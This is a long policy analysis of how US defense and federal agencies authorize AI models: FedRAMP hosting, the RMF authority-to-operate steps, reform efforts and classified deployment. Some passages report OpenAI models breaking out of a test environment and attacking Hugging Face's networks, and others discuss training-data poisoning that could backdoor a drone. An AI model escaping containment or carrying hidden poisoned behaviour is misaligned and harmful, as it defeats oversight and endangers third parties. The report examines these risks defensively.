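| GPT-5.6 | Microsoft's Azure Government | 62 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GenAI.mil (IL5) | About 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 | Amazon's GovCloud | About 3 months |
| GPT-5.4 | GenAI.mil (IL5), first entry | Nearly 6 months |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | GenAI.mil (IL5) | More than 53 days |

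The one-day figure comes from an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). It measures how soon the model became available to federal customers, and an agency may take longer to turn it on. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services got GPT-5.6 in late July, two or three weeks after its release. A civilian department thus met the deadline the Pentagon had set for its own suppliers, with a product cleared for the same broad category of information.

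The two government clouds were slower. GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna reached Amazon's GovCloud on 24 August, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced all three versions for Azure Government on 9 September. GPT-5.4 did not reach GovCloud until June, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform*. The wait on Amazon's cloud roughly halved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6, but two cases are too few to establish a trend.

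These delays matter to the Pentagon because any tool it runs on such a cloud has to wait for the model to arrive there. Given the waits recorded in 2026, a supplier that depended on either cloud would have missed the 30-day target before the Pentagon began its review. But hosting can't fully explain the old model in ChatGPT Mil. GPT-5.6 Terra was on GovCloud a week before the launch, although the Pentagon may not have cleared it for IL5.

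The 30 days also run from a model's public release, which can come weeks after the model is first shared. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a limited group on 26 June, after dealings with the government, and released it to everyone two weeks later. OpenAI complained that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users" and should not become permanent. If it does, officials could have weeks to examine a model before the 30 days begin, which would make the target easier to meet even if they worked no faster.

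### Approving a service and replacing its model

OpenAI could update ChatGPT Enterprise in a day because FedRAMP had approved the cloud service that hosts the model, rather than the model itself. A source told Nextgov/FCW that FedRAMP certifications "apply to the cloud service offering". If the logins, encryption and servers stay the same, the company can offer a new model without repeating the approval process.

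For the same reason, an approved platform can grow quickly. By April 2026 GenAI.mil users had used a Google tool on the portal to build more than 100,000 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents had authority to operate at IL5. Officials can't have examined each one, so they must have relied mainly on the platform's limits.

This makes sense if the danger lies in the servers, but much less if it lies in the model. In the summer of 2026, several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, broke out of a testing environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, said on 23 July that companies with that approach to security did not belong in "the federal marketplace". Agencies still had access to GPT-5.6 in early August. The attack did not come from the government service, and there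 is no public evidence that it put agencies' data at risk. But the assessors who examined ChatGPT Enterprise before April could not have tested how GPT-5.6 would behave, because OpenAI had not yet released it.

The Pentagon has less freedom to work this way. The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires the government to approve material changes, and a new model almost certainly counts as one. Officials could approve updates in advance, within limits, or examine each model and accept some delay.

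The ability to replace the model in a day would be a defect in a verification tool. Each state would want to know that the model checking its data centres was the one its experts had examined, and an American company's notice of a change would not satisfy officials in Beijing. They would have good reason to insist on a fixed version and to treat every update as a new tool.

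## How an authority to operate is granted, and why it takes so long

Once a tool has secure hosting, a military unit still needs an authority to operate (ATO). Officials grant one through the Risk Management Framework (RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote to help agencies comply with the federal information security law. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) applies it to every military system with digital parts, including weapons, and lists 47 tasks in seven steps.

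| Step | What goes in | Who does most of the work | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Prepare | The mission, its users and its data | Senior officials and the system's owner | Assigned roles, a first risk assessment, a boundary around the system |
| 1. Categorize | A description of the system | The owner | A grade for how much harm a breach would do |
| 2. Select | The grade and a catalogue of controls | The owner | A security plan |
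| 3. Implement | The plan | The owner and contractors | Working safeguards, with evidence of them |
| 4. Assess | The plan and the evidence | An assessor | A report on weaknesses and a schedule for fixing them |
| 5. Authorize | The plan, the report and the schedule | The authorizing official | Approval, approval with conditions, or refusal |
| 6. Monitor | Changes to the system and new threats | The owner, the assessor and the authorizing official | Updated documents, and a renewed or withdrawn approval |

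The authorizing official leads or shares the lead on only 11 of the 47 tasks, but those tasks are spread across the process. The official is supposed to approve the grade, the security plan and the assessment plan long before the final decision. A team that follows the rules should therefore know early on what the official wants, but often it doesn't.

### The drone swarm, from contract to paperwork

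In Carroll's hypothetical case, a program manager at the Defense Innovation Unit wants to supply a drone swarm to Air Force, Army and Navy units. The Air Force approves the swarm only after a long process. Because the drones use AI and raw intelligence data, they also need a separate approval from the intelligence agencies.

Before step 0, the manager has to find someone willing to be the authorizing official. The Air Force official for aircraft is a candidate because drones fly, and the Army official for security forces is another because the swarm will guard bases. The Defense Information Systems Agency might take the role because of the command software, or the Navy's research official might because nobody has yet used the swarm in operations. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, each with a field such as finance, logistics or space operations.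 There is no central directory of authorizing officials. A suitable official may also have a backlog of more than a year, as at least one real Defense Innovation Unit program discovered.

Managers in this position are tempted to look for an official who requires less, a practice known as "authorizing official shopping". This saves time, but it makes the strictness of a review depend partly on which official had time to take it on.

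Step 0 should then establish what the chosen official requires, but a newcomer can't easily read the rules that officials will apply to it. In the drone case, the manager spends weeks or months getting credentials for two separate document portals. One official wants forms uploaded by hand, while another wants the system connected to monitoring tools and sends assessors to read the code. Carroll reports that some offices mark blank templates as controlled information and some keep unclassified paperwork only on classified networks. An outside company needs a special certificate and a sponsor in the department to open the website with the Pentagon's guidance on what counts as a significant change.

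This secrecy also affects contracts. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office found that the contracts for three of the five weapons programs it reviewed had no cybersecurity requirements when they were awarded. Contractors told the auditors that they could not work out what the government wanted from phrases such as "comply with the RMF". When the real requirements emerge later, the manager has to amend the contract and take money from other features.

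In step 1 the manager grades the system. The contractor needs an unclassified copy of the drone software for testing, and that copy needs its own ATO. Nobody can say for certain whether it belongs at impact level 4 or the stricter level 5. Moving up to level 5 partway through is much more disruptive than starting there, so the manager chooses level 5. This precaution is sensible for one program, but it adds work that the test system may not need.

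Step 2 is choosing the controls. NIST's catalogue has more than 1,000, and NIST expects agencies to pick those that suit the mission. The manager and the contractor reduce the list to several hundred. The official agrees that they all apply and wants them all in place before granting approval. The manager proposes starting with the most important and adding the rest later, but the official fears that the program will stop spending on security as soon as it has its ATO.

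That fear is reasonable. Program managers are judged on delivering visible capabilities on time, and security work succeeds when nothing happens. Once the official signs, program managers face much less pressure to finish that work.

In step 3 the contractor installs the safeguards and collects evidence, such as scan results and written access policies. Software could produce much of this evidence and keep it current, but the drone team writes static documents because it expects an assessor who doesn't know its tools. It also copies the cloud provider's assessment into its own package by hand. The documents may be out of date by the time the official reads them.

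### Assessment, decision and monitoring

Assessments in step 4 range from a telephone conversation to a physical inspection. The drone assessor's short visit turns into about a month of work because the engineers and the assessor struggle to understand each other. Experienced practitioners describe the same problem with much older technology. Hunt (2025), in *The Pentagon’s software approval process is broken. Here’s how to fix it*, recalls an ATO renewal in which the assessors did not know Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, so her team spent the first few days teaching them. Programs also often wait for a visit because there are few assessment teams.

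In step 5 the package goes to an authorizing official, who may be responsible for hundreds of systems and have only a handful of staff. The official can delegate other tasks to a deputy but must personally decide whether to authorize the system. If the remaining risk is high, the chief information officer of that part of the military must also review the case before the official can grant an ATO.

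When the official finally reads the drone package, they return it to the manager because it lacks a document that nobody had asked for, and the wait starts again. The official eventually grants an ATO for only one year, because the program's funding is guaranteed for only that long and the official doubts that the program could keep the system secure without money. Short-term funding can therefore force a team to repeat the approval process even if its software is sound.

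Step 6 should reduce the need for such repeats, because the team is supposed to monitor the system continuously and report changes. The government has formally required this since 2014, but Carroll finds that it rarely happens and that officials usually review a system again only when its ATO is about to expire.

### How long it takes

Without official figures on approval times, Carroll relied on laws, audits, testimony, news reports and practitioners' accounts. The drone case combines real experiences into one story, so it helps explain how delays happen but is poorly suited to measuring how common they are. Carroll concludes that a newcomer loses a disproportionate share of the time in the early steps, but calls the underlying breakdown of time "notional".

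The study's most concrete numbers come from an internal survey by a cybersecurity firm that Carroll does not name. The firm looked at 20 projects across several federal organisations and found timelines of up to 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to portals. For projects that took over a year, unclear or inaccessible requirements were also cited as a cause. Carroll gives no average, and the agencies that hire such a firm may have harder cases than most.

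*Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025) provides a second set of figures, from the Naval Postgraduate School, a university for military officers. Students there interviewed 17 people in late 2024, mostly from the Air Force, and mapped the process. It was expected to take 6 to 18 months in total, but some cases took 24. Most staff learned of their mistakes only at final approval.

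Wilson, one of the students, wrote in slides also titled *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* that the first phase takes three weeks to six months. This phase seems to cover nearly all the paperwork before the final decision. The team needs approval for 11 documents, and at least nine agencies are involved. Each document typically takes one to three weeks, so handling them one after another would take 11 to 33 weeks. The final decision should then take only one to five days, although a backlog of applications was delaying it.

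Those stages add up to little more than six months, which leaves much of an 18-month approval unexplained. Queues and rejected documents presumably account for a lot of the difference. The interviewees disagreed about where the time goes. Wilson found the most bottlenecks in the early paperwork, while a Navy security manager told the students that the review before accreditation was often the longest phase.

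Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said that an ATO can take up to two years, by which time an AI model would be out of date, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. Stanley was promoting a plan to automate the paperwork, so he had a reason to cite a bad case. His figure matches the students' upper limit but may not independently confirm it, because Wilson's notes show that the problem the Air Force gave the students already included a claim of "up to 24 months."

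| Source | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll | Up to 36 months | The longest of one firm's 20 projects |
| GovCIO Media | Up to two years | An official's upper limit |
| Porchia and Finkenstadt | 6 to 18 months, sometimes 24 | The expected total, from interviews |
| Hunt | 12 to 18 months | Delays that one practitioner describes |
| Wilson | One to five days | The final decision, without a backlog |

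Averaging these figures would be a mistake, because some are maximums, others are typical ranges, and the last covers a single stage. They also have different starting points. Suppose the drone manager signs a contract in January, and the contractor receives clear requirements in September. The official gets a complete package the following June and approves it that October. For the same approval, the manager would correctly report 21 months, the contractor 13 and the official four.

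A first approval for an unfamiliar product probably takes between six months and two years. That is a judgement based on a few dozen people's experience, and it is a poor guide to renewals, which are usually easier if the team has kept its documents up to date.

### Do officials have a reason to delay?

Authorizing officials can be blamed for a breach but have little to fear from a delay, which Carroll argues is one of the main causes of slow approvals. Officials answer to their chief information officer for protecting data, but nobody holds them responsible for delivering new tools. If an official demands another six months of security work, the program pays for it. Asking for one more document is safe for the official, even if soldiers would be better off with the new software. Hunt makes a similar complaint and wants officials held accountable for late approvals, especially when another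 organisation has already approved the product. She works for a technology company, but she has also taken systems through the process in the Air Force, Army and Marine Corps.

Defenders of the system can reply that the military deliberately gives security and purchasing to different leaders, because a program manager with a one-year deadline would be tempted to overlook a serious weakness. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems* also forbids an authorizing official from owning the system under review.

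This is a good reason to keep the decision away from the program manager, but it does not justify letting the official take as long as they like. The Pentagon could require an answer within 60 days and leave the official free to refuse. But an official with hundreds of systems and few staff might meet the deadline by refusing anything difficult, or by approving packages without reading them properly.

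The Pentagon's rules also connect security and the mission more closely than the argument suggests. They tell its organisations to choose authorizing officials from the leaders responsible for missions, and not only from information technology offices, so that the officials weigh both security and the mission. The officials' annual evaluations must cover how well they reduce risk and whether they complete their duties. An evaluator could count long delays against an official when judging whether duties were completed, but the rules set no time limit.

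The Department of Defense requires a user representative for each system, so Carroll goes slightly too far in saying that military instructions do not formally recognise the people who will use it. But Carroll is probably right that these representatives have little influence, because the department does not give them the lead on any of the 47 tasks.

Hunt reports that officials accept "critical or high vulnerabilities" to keep systems available, which suggests that fear of a breach is not the only thing driving their decisions. Civilian reviewers have done something similar. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP reviewers complained in 2024 that a major Microsoft cloud product lacked "proper detailed security documentation", and that FedRAMP authorized it anyway.

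A preference for familiar systems would explain both the delays and the leniency. If an official shuts down a system that thousands of people use, those users will complain the same day, whereas people waiting for a new drone swarm to be approved carry on with what they had. This puts new AI suppliers at a disadvantage, because officials may tolerate a known flaw in an established product more readily than uncertainty about a new one.

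Incentives explain only part of the delay. Even an official who wanted to approve everything quickly would have a queue, and some teams lose months before they have anything to submit. But an office that had to answer for delays would have more reason to fix its portals and publish its requirements.

Congress has created a partial test of the argument that incentives slow approvals. The defense act for fiscal 2026 calls for "mandatory timelines" for authorizing officials who handle cloud-hosted services (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to Carroll, it also requires written reasons for delays and regular reports to Congress on approvals and denials. If waits fall sharply with the same staffing and equally thorough reviews, incentives were probably a large part of the problem, but if waits barely fall, the shortage of reviewers is a better explanation.

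### What AI adds to the assessor's job

An assessor can check ordinary software for known flaws, read its code and test whether each user sees only the permitted files. These checks work on the software around an AI model, but they reveal little about the model itself. A large model consists mainly of weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. The assessor can compare digital fingerprints to confirm that nobody has altered the file, but can't work out what the model will do by reading the numbers. The supplier can't provide a list of the rules the model follows either, because nobody wrote one.

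This leaves room for hidden faults. Someone who tampers with the training data might teach a drone to ignore vehicles with a certain marking, and an ordinary security scan would not detect it. Porchia and Finkenstadt list such data poisoning among the problems that still need research, along with manipulation of a model by an enemy and drift, in which a model's performance gets worse as conditions change.

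Unpredictable output also makes testing harder, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, so passing a test once proves little. If a model gets through 300 independent trials without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time. At that rate, a swarm that makes 10,000 decisions could make nearly 100 mistakes. To bring the limit down to one failure in 10,000, the assessor would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only if the trials resembled real use, and an enemy will look for situations that the testers missed. An assessor who visits for a week or two doesn't have time to test this thoroughly.

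The RMF was not designed to determine whether a tool does its job well, which the Department of Defense tests through a separate process. An ATO for the drone swarm would therefore be much better evidence of how secure it is against intruders than of how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank. Soldiers who hear that a system is "approved" may assume that officials have checked both.

The security requirements for AI are also unfinished. In the same defense act, Congress told the Pentagon to develop physical security and cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys, according to the Congressional Research Service. Until the Pentagon does so, assessors have to adapt requirements written for other kinds of software.

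Frequent updates may be the hardest thing to fit into the approval process. Under the Pentagon's rules, a component inside a larger system gets a lighter review instead of needing its own ATO. A model might count as a component, which would make it fairly easy to replace. But the model determines most of what an AI system does, so an official could reasonably treat a new one as a significant change and reopen the whole approval. Wilson reports that changes force most systems to repeat the entire process. OpenAI went from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 in about four months. At that pace, a team that restarted a six-month approval with each release would never finish.

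Porchia and Finkenstadt suggest research into incremental certification, in which assessors would examine only the part of a model that had changed. This would work well for a new filter or data source. It is much harder for a retrained model, because training can alter all the weights at once and change answers the developer didn't mean to change. The assessor might then have to repeat every test of the model's behaviour, even if the supplier described the update as minor.

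## Attempts to shorten the authority to operate

The Pentagon and Congress have been trying to speed up authorizations since about 2013. Carroll records that in 2025 Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, said she was "blowing up the RMF, blowing up the ATOs", and called them "stupid" and "archaic". Military software still needs an ATO, and most reforms either let a team reuse security work others have done or automate some of the checking.

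### Reusing another office's assessment

Reciprocity should shorten steps 3 and 4, implementation and assessment. If the Army wants software that the Air Force has already approved, the Army's official reads the Air Force's package, works out which findings still apply, asks an assessor to check whatever the Army unit does differently, and issues a separate ATO.

In practice, the Army team may never find the package. Staff can't search across the government's repositories, and the original official has to approve each request for access by hand. With cloud services, the cloud company and its customer share responsibility for some controls, so the new team also has to work out who covered what. Under a 2024 Pentagon playbook, officials should take disputes to the department's chief information officer. Carroll finds that program offices often give up and start a new package, as in the drone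 case.

Congress has tried to encourage reuse through the annual defense authorization acts. The act for fiscal 2023 wrote FedRAMP into law and created a "presumption of adequacy", under which agencies should normally accept a cloud service's existing authorization. It covers only unclassified services. The fiscal 2025 act required the Pentagon to standardize the paperwork and make its officials accept security analysis from other parts of the military. Carroll cites no figure for the time either act has saved.

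The fiscal 2026 act sets deadlines for cloud-hosted products, lets applicants appeal, and requires officials to send stalled cases to their superiors. But it may not help a drone that runs its AI on board, and it exempts officials in the intelligence agencies.

Another provision of that act could matter more for AI. It requires the Pentagon to create a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). If the Army and Air Force required the same test of a model, an Army official would have less reason to reject the Air Force's results.

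### Pre-approved platforms

A platform is a computing environment that officials have already assessed and where a team can install its own software. The Air Force has Platform One, the Navy has Black Pearl, and companies such as Palantir and Second Front sell others. An application on a platform inherits the platform's firewalls, login checks, activity logs and physical security. Carroll reports that these inherited protections can satisfy more than 80% of the required controls, so a team that needed 400 would have fewer than 80 left to implement and document.

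The time saved could be much less than 80%. The team still has to find an authorizing official and wait in the queue, and the remaining controls are specific to its application, so nobody has documented them before. An AI team also has to show how its model behaves, because security controls such as firewalls are not evidence that the model will read a report correctly.

Platforms help most with software designed to run on them. A company whose product was built for a different set-up may have to rebuild it. Platforms also depend on clouds that need approval themselves. An Amazon employee told Carroll that the long approval process can keep the company from bringing its more secure designs to its government clouds.

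### Continuous authorization

Under the ordinary rules, a small change can cause a long delay. In 2021, an Army COVID-19 contact-tracing app spent six months in security review because of a one-line code change, according to Wills (2026) in *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours*.

Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, began using an alternative called continuous authorization in 2018. Its approval covered its development pipeline, the tools and automatic tests that all new code goes through, so the unit could release an update without a new ATO if the update passed the tests. The Pentagon now defines continuous authorization as a state of security so mature that "traditional risk assessments and authorizations become redundant" (quoted in AFCEA's *U.S. Army Officials Launch New Way to Constantly Monitor Risks*). To qualify, a team has had to show since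 2024 that it monitors its controls continuously, defends its system actively and builds security checks into development.

The Army had four approved platforms in April 2026, according to Leo Garciga, then its chief information officer, in Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026). He said the most successful had gone from two development projects at a time to 23, and had delivered its latest piece of work in about a week instead of the usual 30 to 45 days. Another was releasing code for cyber defence every day with little human review.

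These figures are more specific than most claims about faster approval, but they come from the official in charge, and the fall to a week describes one delivery on his best platform. They also measure how fast an approved team can release software, and Carroll notes that continuous authorization does not make the first ATO easier to get. An AI team would also need a pipeline that tested the behaviour of each new model, because faster releases could otherwise put a badly behaved model into use sooner.

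### Software Fast Track and the Risk Management Construct

Arrington announced Software Fast Track in April 2025 and promised to use AI tools to "radically shorten" a process that took months or years, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Under the plan, a company would upload a list of its software's components and an independent assessment. AI tools would check both, and a product that passed would receive a provisional ATO. The plan would shorten the assessment and the wait for a decision, but the company would still have to secure its product and pay for the independent assessment.

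The Pentagon gave itself 90 days to work out the details of its SWFT programme, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Initiates 90-Day Sprint For New Plan To 'Fast Track' Software Acquisition*. It formally began the programme on 1 June and intended to draft the framework by the end of July, after receiving more than 500 responses from industry (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans to Release Final SWFT Framework in July*). In December, eight months after the announcement, Arrington published a summary of the companies' responses (Collins, 2025, *SWFT Industry Feedback Highlight Challenges, Opportunities in Pentagon's Software Security Initiative*). The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many products have gone through the programme or how long they took.

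In September 2025 the department also released the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a set of ten principles for the whole process. They include automation, continuous monitoring, reciprocity and a focus on the few most critical controls. That focus could considerably shorten step 2, the choice of controls. Carroll calls the construct the most comprehensive reform so far but thinks it is too recent to judge. She expects it to help cloud applications more than drones or commercial products designed without government rules in mind.

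### Project Gatekeeper

The Army's newest reform appears to build on a platform from Army Cyber Command. In March 2026 Wills, an Army staff sergeant, reported that the platform had cut approval time from seven months to an average of two hours. The automatic assessment takes about five minutes, and the platform's developers consider software that passes it to be secure enough for most Army systems "at any classification level".

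Wills does not say how many applications the average is based on and gives no source for the seven months. The two hours also seem to start when a developer uploads finished code. If the seven months included writing the documents and fixing the software, the two figures measure different things.

Project Gatekeeper opens this kind of testing to companies. A company uploads its code to an isolated environment, automated tools scan it, and the company fixes whatever they find. Code that passes moves into an IL5 environment. *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants the process to take minutes instead of months. Officials say they have not lowered the security requirements.

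A company can also submit code before it has a contract. Chiulli said some Army organisations had refused even to talk to suppliers without an ATO, which is very hard to get without a government customer.

Gatekeeper went live on 23 October 2026, but only for people with a Defense Department access card (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). Most cardholders already work for the military or one of its contractors, so most of the newcomers Gatekeeper is meant to help could not log in. The Army had hoped to admit them by mid-November through Login.gov, the government's public sign-in service, but on 20 November Chiulli said officials were still working on it.

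Frontier AI models were not part of the launch either. Chiulli expected to add them "next quarter", starting with OpenAI's (Harper, 2026, *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper*). Good scanning tools already exist, and he did not want to pay for a language model to repeat their work. Companies would connect through their own AI accounts, so that only they could see the records of their code.

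The Army has published no results yet. Even if a scan takes minutes, it covers only the code. An official still has to decide whether a unit should use the product for a particular job. Chiulli is asking the other services to accept Gatekeeper's results. If the Navy refuses, for example, a company will need another review to sell to it.

### AI that writes and checks the paperwork

The Space Force has made the boldest claim about AI speeding up approvals. Seth Whitworth, its acting chief information security officer, told a conference in April 2026 that getting ATOs and other security certifications used to take 3 to 18 months and "can now be done in weeks and days". CyberScoop's *Space Force official touts AI’s impact on cyber compliance*, the original report, gives no data to support this. Whitworth did not say how many systems he meant, from what point he measured the time, or whether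 the approvals were new or renewals.

Whitworth's words could mean a fall from three months to several weeks just as well as a fall from 18 months to days, which compares the slowest old case with the fastest new one. He also said that he still gives AI output "extra scrutiny" because he has not seen "the trusted validation", so at least some of the time saved on writing goes into checking.

Whitworth also argues that a language model could improve the quality of reviews because it can follow the connections between programs better than an assessor can. An assessor usually examines one system at a time, but a moderate risk in one program can spread to every program connected to it.

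The Pentagon is also testing AI agents that write compliance documents. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, complained of people having to "type out massive pages of documents every time", according to GovCIO Media. The agents could shorten step 3, but they won't reduce the queue for a decision and might lengthen it, because officials will receive more packages if these are quicker to write. Officials may also have more software to review, because AI speeds up software development. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department put new procedures for such development into effect in September.

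| Reform | Work it mainly shortens | Announced target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Implementing and assessing controls | None | None |
| Pre-approved platforms | Implementing and assessing controls | None | Over 80% of controls met, time saved unknown |
| Continuous authorization | Updates after the first ATO | None | 30–45 days to about a week, for one delivery |
| Software Fast Track | Assessment and decision | "Radically" shorter | None |
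| Risk Management Construct | Potentially every step | None | None |
| Army Cyber Command's platform | Assessment and decision | None | Seven months to two hours, sample unknown |
| Project Gatekeeper | Assessment of code | Minutes | None |
| Space Force's use of AI | Not specified | None | 3–18 months to "weeks and days", no data |

All three reported reductions in approval time come from the organisations that made the changes, and none includes a comparison with similar software that went through the old process. They are reasonable evidence that a prepared team can get approval quickly, but they do not show that a typical new supplier now waits less.

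### What a decade of reform has missed

Carroll argues that the reforms have mostly helped teams that already have an ATO, and that almost none has addressed the early steps, where newcomers lose much of their time. Congress came closest in the fiscal 2021 act, which required the military to put security criteria in its requests for bids. But the program managers who wrote those requests often could not find out what the criteria were.

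She also complains that most reforms make it easier for officials to approve software quickly but give them no reason to do so. She considers the fiscal 2026 act the only exception.

The argument is persuasive, although Carroll's breakdown of the time is only notional. Gatekeeper, which the Army announced two months after Carroll's study appeared, partly addresses it. Gatekeeper lets a company test its code before it has a contract and so learn some of the requirements early, but the company still has to find an official willing to take responsibility for the product.

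### Carroll's proposals and their risks

Carroll's simplest proposal is that the government publish each authorizing official's remit and critical controls. This would save newcomers weeks or months of searching. She argues that security standards can be public in the same way as cryptographic algorithms, which experts publish while keeping only the keys secret. Attackers might learn something from seeing which controls an office treats as less important, but NIST's full catalogue of controls is already public.

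Carroll also wants every office to accept documents in the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, a machine-readable NIST format. The alternative is to let each office keep its own forms and have AI translate between them, much as tax software handles the rules of different states. She rejects this because the translations would become less accurate as the forms diverged.

Her more ambitious ideas rely on AI agents. Once a system met the critical controls, AI "red teams" would attack it continuously to find weaknesses, and officials would stop working through the remaining controls as a checklist. A "reciprocity agent" would collect assessments from across the government. If somebody found a flaw in a cloud service, this agent would alert the red team of every system that used it, and each red team would test whether the flaw endangered its own system.

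Finally, one valid ATO would let every service use a product, unless the product or mission was on a "no list" of exceptions such as nuclear command systems. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group, had suggested going further by no longer requiring approval before use and making companies pay if something went wrong. Carroll objects that a fine cannot undo the loss of secret data.

She concedes that the agents would bring serious risks. A reciprocity agent would hold a record of weaknesses across the government, which would make it an obvious target for foreign spies. She proposes disguising the names of systems and units, having people check what leaves the repository, and trying the idea first on unclassified systems where a breach would do little harm.

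The agents could also be wrong, and people might trust them too readily (automation bias) or stop thinking for themselves. Carroll replies that many assessors already tick boxes for technology they do not understand. That is a fair point about individual reviews, but human assessors make different mistakes, while a blind spot in an AI tool used by every office could affect them all. A red-team agent that escaped its limits could also damage the system it was testing. This risk is easier to take seriously since OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026.

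Carroll rates automatic reciprocity as "easy" to introduce, which seems optimistic. She says it depends heavily on AI red teams to find problems after a product spreads, and she rates those as "hard". If the Pentagon adopted reciprocity before setting up the red teams, a mistake in one approval could reach every service before anyone was looking for it.

### Why reciprocity works at all

Reciprocity has been disappointing even where conditions favour it. The Army and the Air Force belong to the same department and choose controls from the same NIST catalogue. If their officials disagree, the department's chief information officer can decide, and Congress can order both services to cooperate. If the Army relies on a careless Air Force assessment and loses data, the department's secretary has to answer for the loss whichever service was at fault. This gives the Air Force some reason to be honest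 and the Army some reason to believe it.

Reuse becomes harder as these ties weaken. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies serve the same government but have separate chief information officers, and federal law holds each agency responsible for its own systems. Carroll finds that military reforms don't affect what the intelligence agencies require. She thinks Congress or the White House budget office will probably have to make the two sides work together.

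Reciprocity also requires an office to show others where its systems are weak. The Air Force can give the Army a list of unfixed flaws because the Army does not want to exploit them. A rival state would have reason to use the same list in an attack, and no higher authority could order the two states to share it.

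## Approval for classified networks and intelligence data

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies often repeat each other's security reviews, and many classified AI tools need approval from both. For example, a tool that sorts intercepted messages may run on a military system but read data that belongs to an intelligence agency. It also has to run on a network with no direct connection to the public internet, so its supplier can't update it remotely.

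### Hosting, buildings and staff

The military's network for secret data is SIPRNet. Its main network for top-secret data, JWICS, also carries sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Cloud companies serve such networks from separate data centres with their own servers, staff and AI chips. Amazon opened the first top-secret cloud region for the intelligence agencies in 2014, and Microsoft, Google and Oracle now sell top-secret hosting too.

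Approval for secret data works much as it does at IL4 and IL5, except that the cloud must meet IL6 requirements and the people who run the servers need secret clearances. The Pentagon's official scale stops at IL6, which is presumably why Breaking Defense called IL7 "semi-official". Top-secret clouds generally go through the intelligence agencies' process instead.

The supplier needs approval as well. Before a company can hold classified material, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency examines its owners, its managers and any foreign influence over it. Anthropic's 18 months of vetting were for this kind of clearance. The supplier's engineers then need personal clearances, which commonly take more than six months at the top-secret level. They can work with SCI only in a room that officials have accredited for its locks, alarms, soundproofing and protection against electronic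 eavesdropping.

A supplier can avoid some of the need for its own secure facilities and cleared staff by providing its model through a contractor that already has them, as Anthropic did with Palantir. But this makes faults harder to fix. An analyst who gets a bad answer about a classified report can't send the conversation to the supplier, so someone with a clearance has to reproduce the fault with unclassified data or work around it inside the network.

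### Moving a model onto an isolated network

The supplier packages the model's weights with the software that runs them and records a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the files that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters them. Staff scan the package for malicious code, then transfer it to the classified network on a disk or through a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. There, engineers recompute the hash to confirm that they have the right files, install the model on local chips and test it. An authorizing official then decides whether people may use it.

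A matching hash shows that the files match what the supplier sent, but the supplier's copy may already have been faulty. Scanning catches some dangers, such as older file formats that can run a hidden program when someone opens the model, but it will not find harmful behavior that the model learned in training.

Copying a model's files accounts for little of the delay. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill a terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection could transfer in a little over two hours. Most of the delay must therefore come from checks, approvals and finding chips to run the model on.

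The shortage of chips is an old problem. Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that studied generative AI from August 2023 until late 2024, found that even the most advanced pilot projects lacked computing power. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* urged the department to tell suppliers how much classified cloud capacity it would need. The department's AI chief was still complaining about capacity in September 2026. A commercial cloud can move spare chips from one customer to another, but an isolated data centre has only the chips inside it. If engineers want to compare an old model with a new one before switching, the data centre needs enough chips to run both at once.

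Isolation gives the agency control over updates, because the tool doesn't change until someone carries in a new version. But known faults also stay in place until then.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are easier to bring in because the agency can install them without the developer's help. The developer also can't take them back. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called the inclusion of open models in the May 2026 agreements "a new effort here at the department", Breaking Defense reported.

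### Why intelligence data needs a second approval

A military authorizing official has the authority to accept risks to military data but not to an intelligence agency's data. This division makes sense because the agency is harmed if its data leaks. If a military chatbot reveals that the CIA has an informant in a foreign ministry, the CIA loses the informant, so it wants a say in what the chatbot can read.

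Any system that holds SCI needs the second ATO. The rules for it come from Intelligence Community Directive 503, which the Director of National Intelligence first issued in 2008. The director's chief information officer delegates authority to the agencies, whose authorizing officials sign the approvals.

Some military officials hold delegated authority from both sides and can sign both approvals. The program then doesn't need a second official, but Carroll notes that the official still answers to two chief information officers and must follow the procedures of each. Few officials hold both delegations, and outsiders will struggle to find them. In Carroll's hypothetical drone case, the program manager cannot access the secure networks and directories that the intelligence agencies use to manage approvals.

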